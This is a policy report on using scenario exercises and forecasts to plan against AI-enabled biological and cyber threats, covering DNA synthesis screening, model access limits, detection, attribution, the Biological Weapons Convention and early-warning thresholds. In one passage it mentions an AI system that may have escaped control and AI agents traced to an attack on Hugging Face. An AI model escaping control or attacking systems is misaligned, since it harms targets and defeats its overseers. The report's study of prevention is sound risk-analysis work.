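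| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05 | 49.95 | 50 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8 | 25% | 99.85% |

In this invented division, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. The 25 per cent is also very sensitive to small changes in the evidence. If the concerned group's evidence for a catastrophe rose from 0.05 to 0.1 points, its probability would rise to 40 per cent. A minister who heard only the original figure would not know how little evidence it rested on.

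Lohn's method is sensitive to how experts' uncertainty is interpreted. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of their judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 per cent, but if it is confidence that nothing will happen, the combined Belief is only 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn admits that such differences are an important shortcoming and that he is still trying to quantify the unknowable.

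The practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against. The Federation of American Scientists cites both Danzig and Lohn to support its view that policymakers cannot avoid making assumptions about AI's future. It wants policymakers to state those assumptions openly so that others can test them.

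*Dark Speculation (2025)* proposes combining stories with estimates. Analysts write stories about plausible catastrophes, estimate the loss and probability of each, and repeat both steps. Writing the stories helps them find dangers that no forecaster has thought to ask about. But analysts who have just written a vivid story are poor judges of its probability, so a separate group should probably make the estimates. That group should also estimate broad classes of events, such as any human-caused epidemic above a certain size, because an estimate for one detailed plot is hard to judge and easy to misread.

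### Does scenario work improve decisions?

The best available experiment measured the accuracy of forecasts rather than the quality of plans. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence.

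In the tournament's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the survey part included 1,593 people. They estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by the end of 2011. The researchers graded the estimates with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

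Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. The scores below are simple averages of the results for people who worked alone, people who saw others' estimates and people who worked in teams.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
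| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, possibly because imagining alternatives is most useful before much news has arrived, though the researchers did not test this. They dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the methods that had worked best.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for scenario planning. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while the exercises on AI have horizons of one to more than 20 years. The scenario training also included warnings about common errors, which may account for some of its effect. Most importantly, a government uses scenarios to find policies that hold up in several futures, and it could do this well without making any accurate forecasts.

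Mellers and colleagues noted that researchers seldom evaluate training methods scientifically, because doing so is expensive and difficult. None of the seven AI exercises in the table compared its participants' later decisions with those of similar people who had read an ordinary briefing. Shell's success in the 1970s has the same weakness as evidence. Participants often say that an exercise was valuable, and they may be right, but people can enjoy a workshop and learn a lot without making different decisions afterwards.

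### Who attends and who pays

The choice of participants affects which dangers a group notices and which remedies it trusts. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a review of methods, Avin (2024) notes that a narrow group gives a partial view, while a very broad one can become unmanageable. A survey can reach more people than a workshop, but Avin points out that it shows what they think rather than why.

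The Munich group, for example, didn't include the leading AI companies, so it knew more about screening orders than about restricting models. UNIDIR built its scenarios with only one expert from Africa. Such gaps are hard to correct later because a group can vote only for dangers that someone has mentioned.

Avin thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising methods, provided they are realistic and use good data. The chapter led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI, so Avin is partly judging a method that its supporters went on to use. Avin also warns about the need to entertain, though mainly in fiction. Novels and films compete for an audience, so they favour extreme events and robots over slow changes in software and institutions. Crisis exercises have a milder version of this problem, since their organisers must hold busy people's attention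 for a few hours.

Funders can influence an exercise without dictating its findings. They choose which questions to fund, and organisers may invite people the funder knows. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the Federation's workshops, campaigns on dangers from AI. The resulting report gives little space to the view that AI is overrated. The funding may not have caused this emphasis, since specialists in global catastrophes might have chosen it anyway.

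Danzig's paper is a less obvious case: DARPA supported it, and some of his favourite examples of adaptable production are DARPA programmes. The examples may be good, but someone without that support might have chosen others or looked harder for failures. Organisers could make such influence easier to judge by publishing who proposed the topic, who chose the participants and who declined to attend.

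### Why crises leave out benefits

Crisis exercises usually show fewer benefits of a technology than scenario sets that describe several futures, because the exercises begin after something has gone wrong. Players have two hours to deal with an attack or an epidemic, so the exercise leaves out a patient who received a better diagnosis five years earlier. Any benefits that do appear are usually tools for ending the crisis, such as a faster vaccine.

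The scenarios in a set have to differ meaningfully from one another, which encourages their writers to include at least one where things go fairly well. But the British government deliberately left largely favourable scenarios out of its first set in 2023.

The OECD article *AI's potential futures* uses a third approach, listing ten benefits, including faster scientific discovery and better healthcare, next to ten risks. The equal lists ensure that readers see both sides, but they don't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The ten risks don't include biological misuse, although it is the subject of the Munich exercise and one of RAND's best-known crises, so a reader who knew only the OECD's list would have a very different idea of what to prevent.

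The imbalance matters most when people choose restrictions. Players who have just watched a fictional epidemic kill millions will readily accept a rule that slows research, because they have seen the deaths but not the treatments that would be lost. Organisers could correct for this by estimating how much each measure would hold back research, such as how many projects it would delay and for how long. The estimates would be rough, but players would at least have to consider them.

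### Leaving out dangerous detail

Writers of scenarios about dual-use technology also have to decide how much to publish. A realistic account can show a hospital or a DNA supplier what to watch for, but it could also give an attacker ideas or save them time. Writers can usually avoid this problem by describing the stages of an attack, its warning signs and possible responses without explaining how to carry it out.

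To decide whether a detail belongs in a scenario, designers can ask whether removing it would change any decision that participants have to make. A health minister needs to know that a disease spreads before symptoms appear and that no vaccine exists, but not how somebody made the disease. Technical steps are also worth removing because they make a plot more persuasive without making it more likely.

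If organisers publish only part of a scenario, outsiders can't check whether the plot is technically possible. Organisers can ask a few specialists with the right clearance to review the full version, then publish the reviewers' names and overall judgement. Complete secrecy would be worse because it would feed the kind of suspicion that met the monkeypox exercise.

AI probably makes caution about publishing scenarios more important. A vague outline used to be of little use to an untrained reader, but a model might now help that reader fill in some of what the writer left out. The experiments with novices suggest that models help more with planning than with laboratory work, which is a reason to review old publishing habits rather than stop publishing scenarios.

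### AI as a writer of scenarios

Many planners already use AI to help write scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), produced with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 specialists in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of these, 69 per cent used it to analyse trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent to scan for new developments.

Speed was the benefit of AI that respondents mentioned most often (39 per cent), well ahead of new ideas (12 per cent) and better scenario development (10 per cent). The most common concern, at 30 per cent, was that the results were unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others worried about bias from training data that are mostly Western, historical and in English. The respondents came from three foresight networks and reported on their own work, so the survey shows what these specialists think of AI,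 not whether it improved their scenarios. Models have also improved considerably since they answered.

AI could help with people's tendency, described above, to underrate disasters that can happen in many unlikely ways. A model can suggest 20 routes to a disaster in a minute. But 20 stories from the same model may all repeat the same assumption from its training data, so they are not independent opinions. A model can also easily add convincing causes and motives to any plot, which makes the conjunction effect more dangerous. Planners would do better to ask the model for short lists of possible causes first, and to write a full story only after people have checked the list.

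Only 53 per cent of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in this work, compared with 93 per cent in the private sector, and rules on confidential data prevented some from using it fully. These rules are sensible for dual-use subjects, because an official who pastes an unpublished attack scenario into an off-the-shelf tool may send sensitive material outside the government. Half of all respondents relied on such tools, and only 27 per cent of those already using AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

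## What the exercises imply for prevention and what has been done

People in very different exercises, such as simulations of a cyber crisis and a pandemic, asked for several of the same measures, even when they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. They didn't reach these views fully independently, but their agreement is still useful evidence for those measures.

| Point of action | Who favoured it | Where they conflict |
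|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models and design tools | Munich participants, some RAND players, the Federation of American Scientists | Other RAND players would rather pursue hostile actors |
| Acquisition of materials | Munich participants, the Federation | Whether voluntary checks are enough |
| Detection | Munich participants, RAND's Viral Uplift players, the Federation | Very little |
| Attribution | RAND players in several crises, NTI after its 2021 and 2022 exercises | Whether to act before the evidence is clear |
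| Response | Munich participants, RAND players | How drastic it should be |
| Communication between states | Pauwels, RAND's Robot Insurgency players, the Federation | Many Cyber Surprise players preferred to act against China |

Detection causes the least conflict. Restrictions on models are more controversial, because they burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

In January 2026 RAND and Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, held a workshop in Washington on measures against AI-enabled biological threats. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), published in May, contains the proceedings. The 22 participants worked in small teams on different parts of the chain that leads to harm, such as AI model capabilities, supply chain weaknesses and governance gaps. They proposed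 measures and identified what each one depends on, how it could fail and what trade-offs it would involve. This is more demanding than judging a prepared list, as the Munich participants did. But people are often poor at finding faults in their own proposals, so a separate team playing the attacker would be a better test. A government with a limited budget would also still have to choose among the wide range of measures the workshop produced.

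### Access to models and design tools

Checks on users apply before a group like KILL-9, the extremists in the Munich exercise, buys any material. They might also prevent an accident like the one in Viral Uplift.

These checks delay honest researchers and add to their paperwork. The burden is probably greatest for small laboratories and for scientists in poorer countries, whose institutions a developer may not recognise. Applying strict checks only to the most dangerous tools could reduce this burden. UNIDIR (2026) describes a RAND project, the Risk Index Observatory, that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk for this purpose.

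Open-weight models are the main weakness in prevention. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the developer of such a model as having almost no ability to reduce misuse, because other people can retrain the model and nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model has the most control, though the panel considers even that control insufficient at present. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to decide before the developer releases it.

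INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, proposes that governments consider limiting open access to some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The wording is cautious, but both Chinese and American organisations are among the 15 that endorsed the paper's 20 recommendations. This is encouraging because a limit applied by only one of the two countries would do little.

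Developers of biological design tools still mostly decide for themselves how to manage access to them. The European Union has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

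The law defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A program that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify. The Commission can therefore act on a language model that helps someone plan an attack, but perhaps not on the kind of tool that KILL-9 used.

Government testing institutes could supply the independent expertise that RAND's players repeatedly asked for. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, and the United States has a similar centre. Their main limitation is access. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff they need. INHR/CNAS also recommends testing models together with the robots and other tools they work with. This would suit AI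 convergence much better than testing models alone, because a model that is harmless by itself may be harmful when it controls a laboratory.

### Acquisition of materials

Synthesis screening applies when a digital design has to be made into physical material. The scientists at the Trieste simulation described below also stressed this step, noting that AI tools produce digital outputs and that turning these into anything physical takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. Someone using an open-weight model still needs material, so screening is useful even after restrictions on models have failed.

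The extra cost to research may be modest. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American biotechnology firms already follow the standards in a proposed US law, so their customers would notice little change. Small suppliers would have to pay for new software and staff, but free tools can help, such as the open-source screening system from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. UNIDIR lists this system among the practical aids for the Biological Weapons Convention.

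An attacker can respond by looking for a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. If four-fifths of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of being screened, but one who chooses carefully may avoid screening altogether. The suppliers that don't screen therefore matter far more than their market share suggests. Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA matter for the same reason, and INHR/CNAS recommends that screening rules cover their manufacturers too.

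American rules on nucleic acid screening have become less certain since 2025. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding, which an executive order overrode in 2025. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the existing framework. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in a letter whether a new framework existed. In September, ASPR was still promising an update on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

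Even the old framework applied only to federally funded research. This gap would have mattered in the Munich scenario, because KILL-9 posed as a start-up and had its own funds. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* points out that the 2025 order also calls for a strategy to cover research without federal funding.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would close much of the gap by requiring the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The bill, which has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026.

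Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but it can't become law until the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

### Detection

Earlier detection would have helped in every pandemic exercise, whether the cause was an attack or an accident. It puts little direct burden on research, but it takes money from health budgets and reduces privacy, especially if governments combine medical records with data on purchases or communications. The Trieste participants thought AI could spot patterns of secret purchases but probably couldn't determine anyone's intent, so investigators would have to follow up each case.

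Disease surveillance remains useful when attackers use open models, because patients fall ill whichever tool was used. But a new organism may be hard to identify without advanced equipment, and false reports could hide a real outbreak or draw attention to an imaginary one. Monitoring for general signs, such as an unexplained rise in severe illness, is therefore a useful addition to testing for known diseases.

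UNIDIR describes an early-stage project at two Hamburg universities that uses AI to detect when the bacteria in an industrial process differ from those expected, which might mean someone has substituted a harmful strain. The researchers want to do this without exposing the company's confidential methods. Their work addresses the tampering with biological production that Pauwels worried about in 2019.

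### Attribution

Finding the culprit after an attack can prevent a second one and keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country, as players in Cyber Surprise risked doing. To make this possible, laboratories and AI companies would have to keep better records and sometimes show them to investigators, which is a burden and may expose trade secrets. Even then, an attacker can plant false evidence, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer.

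The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, called for a review of its rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). There is a good case for updating the core rules, which date from 1989, but states that expect to be accused could use a review to make investigations harder to start. The mechanism is also limited to alleged weapons use, so it doesn't provide part of what NTI asked for after its exercises: a way to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin.

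### Response

Spare factories, medical stocks, backup power and isolated networks reduce the damage from an attack or an accident, whichever AI model was involved. They hardly restrict research, but they are expensive, and a government may pay for them for decades without using them.

Attackers can choose a target that preparations don't cover. In NTI's 2022 scenario, for example, the virus first infected cattle, which a stock of human vaccine would not have protected. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures under the convention must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled threats and threats to agriculture and materiel. Adaptable production is a better defence than a large stock of one product, though it takes time to start.

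### Communication between states

In a crisis like Cyber Surprise, an early call from Beijing could have explained that LING MAO was repairing Chinese networks or had escaped control. Such calls would hardly hinder research, but the caller may not know the truth or may have reasons to hide it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so an American official who received a call in the first few days could truthfully have said only that nobody knew. A state could also use such a call to blame a deliberate attack on a rogue system.

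The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported that the two governments also agreed to a wider dialogue, with another exchange due by November. INHR/CNAS had recommended a similar arrangement, with an official contact point in each country and regular sharing of information about threats that combine AI and biology.

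The channel is one of the few new measures that match what RAND's players wanted, but its value will depend on details such as which incidents the two sides must report and how quickly. The two sides could test it with a joint exercise in which neither team knows at first whether the attack was deliberate.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal system for verifying compliance. A working group set up in 2022 is trying to strengthen the convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven subjects on the group's agenda, including verification, national laws, help for members under attack, and a way to review new science.

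The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026, and UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists its tenth session for 7 to 11 December. The outcome was still open at the start of December. Members hold their annual meeting the week after that session and a review conference in 2027.

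CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes a good deal of progress in August. Delegates agreed on the section about confidence-building measures, the reports members exchange about their biological activities, and on most of the text about what future talks on verification might cover. By the end, 93.5 per cent of the draft was marked green, for agreed text, or yellow.

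That figure probably makes success look closer than it is, because the members decide by consensus and one unresolved paragraph can block the rest. They disagree most about transfers of materials and technology. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that could contribute to weapons. AI intensifies this dispute because one government may see a model as a medical tool while another sees the same model as a security risk. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

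An agreement would not have stopped KILL-9 directly, because terrorists don't sign treaties. It could help indirectly if it led more states to pass and enforce laws on laboratories and suppliers, which would leave such a group fewer places to buy from.

### A rehearsal in Trieste

One proposal before the working group would create a permanent body to advise members on new science, including AI. A group open to experts from any member state would gather information, and a smaller committee would examine it in more depth. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 scientific academies, tried out this model before states had agreed to it.

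The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes two meetings. The first, held online in November 2023, was run like the open group but by invitation only, and was meant to focus the questions. For the second, a smaller group of 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. After three briefings, they split into two groups and discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security over at least the next five years.

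They found many possible benefits. AI could help screen DNA orders, trace the source of an outbreak, develop vaccines, and summarise the reports that members exchange. They were concerned about the design of toxic proteins, easier access to dangerous organisms, and false scientific papers that could mislead governments in a crisis. They noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. Some of their points conflict. For example, they thought AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but also that the cost of using it well could widen the gap.

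Two of their worries rarely appear in the crisis exercises. One was that too much regulation might harm biosecurity. The other was that attention to AI could distract governments from older biological threats, which may be more probable. Participants have little chance to raise the second worry in an exercise that begins with an AI-enabled virus, because the organisers have already chosen the threat.

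The organisers concluded that the model had worked. The meeting did show that scientists from many countries could discuss a divisive subject and agree on an account of what they had said. But it was also by invitation, and the group didn't try to write recommendations, which is where a real advisory body would probably face the most disagreement. As practical next steps, participants suggested a plain guide to AI for diplomats and a temporary working group of specialists. UNIDIR reports that members of existing advisory bodies have found it useful to record dissenting views openly. The new body could do the same instead of making its advice vague to avoid objections.

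### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are meant to report the evidence and the disagreements without prescribing policy. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers dual-use risks.

The evidence is more detailed for cyber technology. In April 2026, developers gave selected organisations early access to advanced models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This shows a large benefit for defenders, but the same ability would help an attacker who had the model first. The panel notes that many organisations, particularly in poorer countries, did not have early access.

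It reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use harmful biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". This fits the inconclusive laboratory trial with beginners.

The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, which the panel interprets as also excluding biological and chemical misuse in the military domain. State weapons programmes and nuclear warning systems are therefore outside its remit, although both are central to several of the scenarios.

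The panel does a little forward-looking work. For instance, it notes that if the present trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but this projects one trend and does not compare alternative futures. The panel plans to publish regular assessments and short thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and financial markets. Its plans include no scenarios, and the published list of briefs has none on AI and biology. The panel is therefore not the foresight body that Pauwels proposed in 2019, though it could supply such a body with evidence.

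It also found more than 40 types of AI governance measure, but few come with any measurement of whether they work in practice. This is a serious gap for prevention, because a government can't tell which measures to keep when money is short.

### From a scenario to an early-warning indicator

Planners can use a scenario to decide in advance what sign would trigger a measure. UNIDIR describes related work by King's College London and VERTIC, an organisation that specialises in verifying treaties. They mapped possible routes to a biological weapon, listed the signs an outsider could observe along each one, and checked which monitoring measures would detect those signs. They found gaps in the reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange.

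In the British scenario Open Frontier, anyone can download a capable model. Suppose a government in this situation has prepared a stricter form of synthesis screening, in which specialists review every sensitive order and visit new customers. This would slow honest laboratories, so the government wants to use it only when AI makes dangerous biology much easier for beginners.

The indicator is how much the newest closed models help beginners with harmless laboratory tasks. The threshold is reached when people with the model succeed at least twice as often as people with only the internet. The government tests closed models because open-weight models take about three months to catch up, according to the British estimate for 2026, and this delay gives the government time to prepare.

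| Step | Who acts | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trial with the new model | AI Security Institute | 8 weeks |
| Check the result and advise the minister | Independent biologists and statisticians | 1 week |
| Bring in stricter screening for six months | Science minister, with powers Parliament has already granted | 1 week |
| Review orders and report refusals | DNA suppliers | From week 11 |

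Three months is about 13 weeks, so this plan leaves three weeks to spare. It works only if the institute gets the model on the day it is released and has participants ready. The legal powers must also exist beforehand, since a new law could easily take longer to pass than the whole plan takes.

Any threshold will produce some false alarms and miss some dangerous models. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, that six months of stricter screening costs 20 million pounds in staff and delayed research, and that the expected harm is 200 million pounds if the government does not react to a dangerous model.

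| Threshold for success with AI | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost | Total cost if each miss costs £1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 48 | 2 | 285 | £7.1 billion | £8.7 billion |
| 2 times as high | 40 | 10 | 95 | £4.7 billion | £12.7 billion |
| 3 times as high | 25 | 25 | 19 | £5.9 billion | £25.9 billion |

The total cost is the number of alarms, true and false, times 20 million pounds, plus the number of misses times the cost of a miss. At the middle threshold, 135 alarms cost 2.7 billion pounds and ten misses cost 2 billion, for a total of 4.7 billion. About seven in ten of these alarms are false, but the indicator is still worth having, because never reacting would cost 10 billion pounds and keeping strict screening in place for every model would cost 20 billion.

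If a miss costs a billion pounds, the lowest threshold becomes the best, even though it produces three times as many false alarms as the middle one. Officials therefore have to agree on the cost of a miss before they can choose a threshold sensibly. The table also leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms, which may lead suppliers and laboratories to take the next warning less seriously.

The trial's statistical power matters as much as the threshold. The 2025 trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. A trial that weak would miss about 32 of the 50 dangerous models instead of ten, so the institute would need many more participants or easier tasks at which more people succeed.

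This indicator would also miss a group like KILL-9, whose trained scientists might benefit from a model that does little for beginners. To detect such a group, the government could use a second indicator, such as two or more suppliers refusing the same customer, and have the police investigate that customer within days. The police would end up investigating some honest start-ups, but other laboratories could keep ordering as usual.
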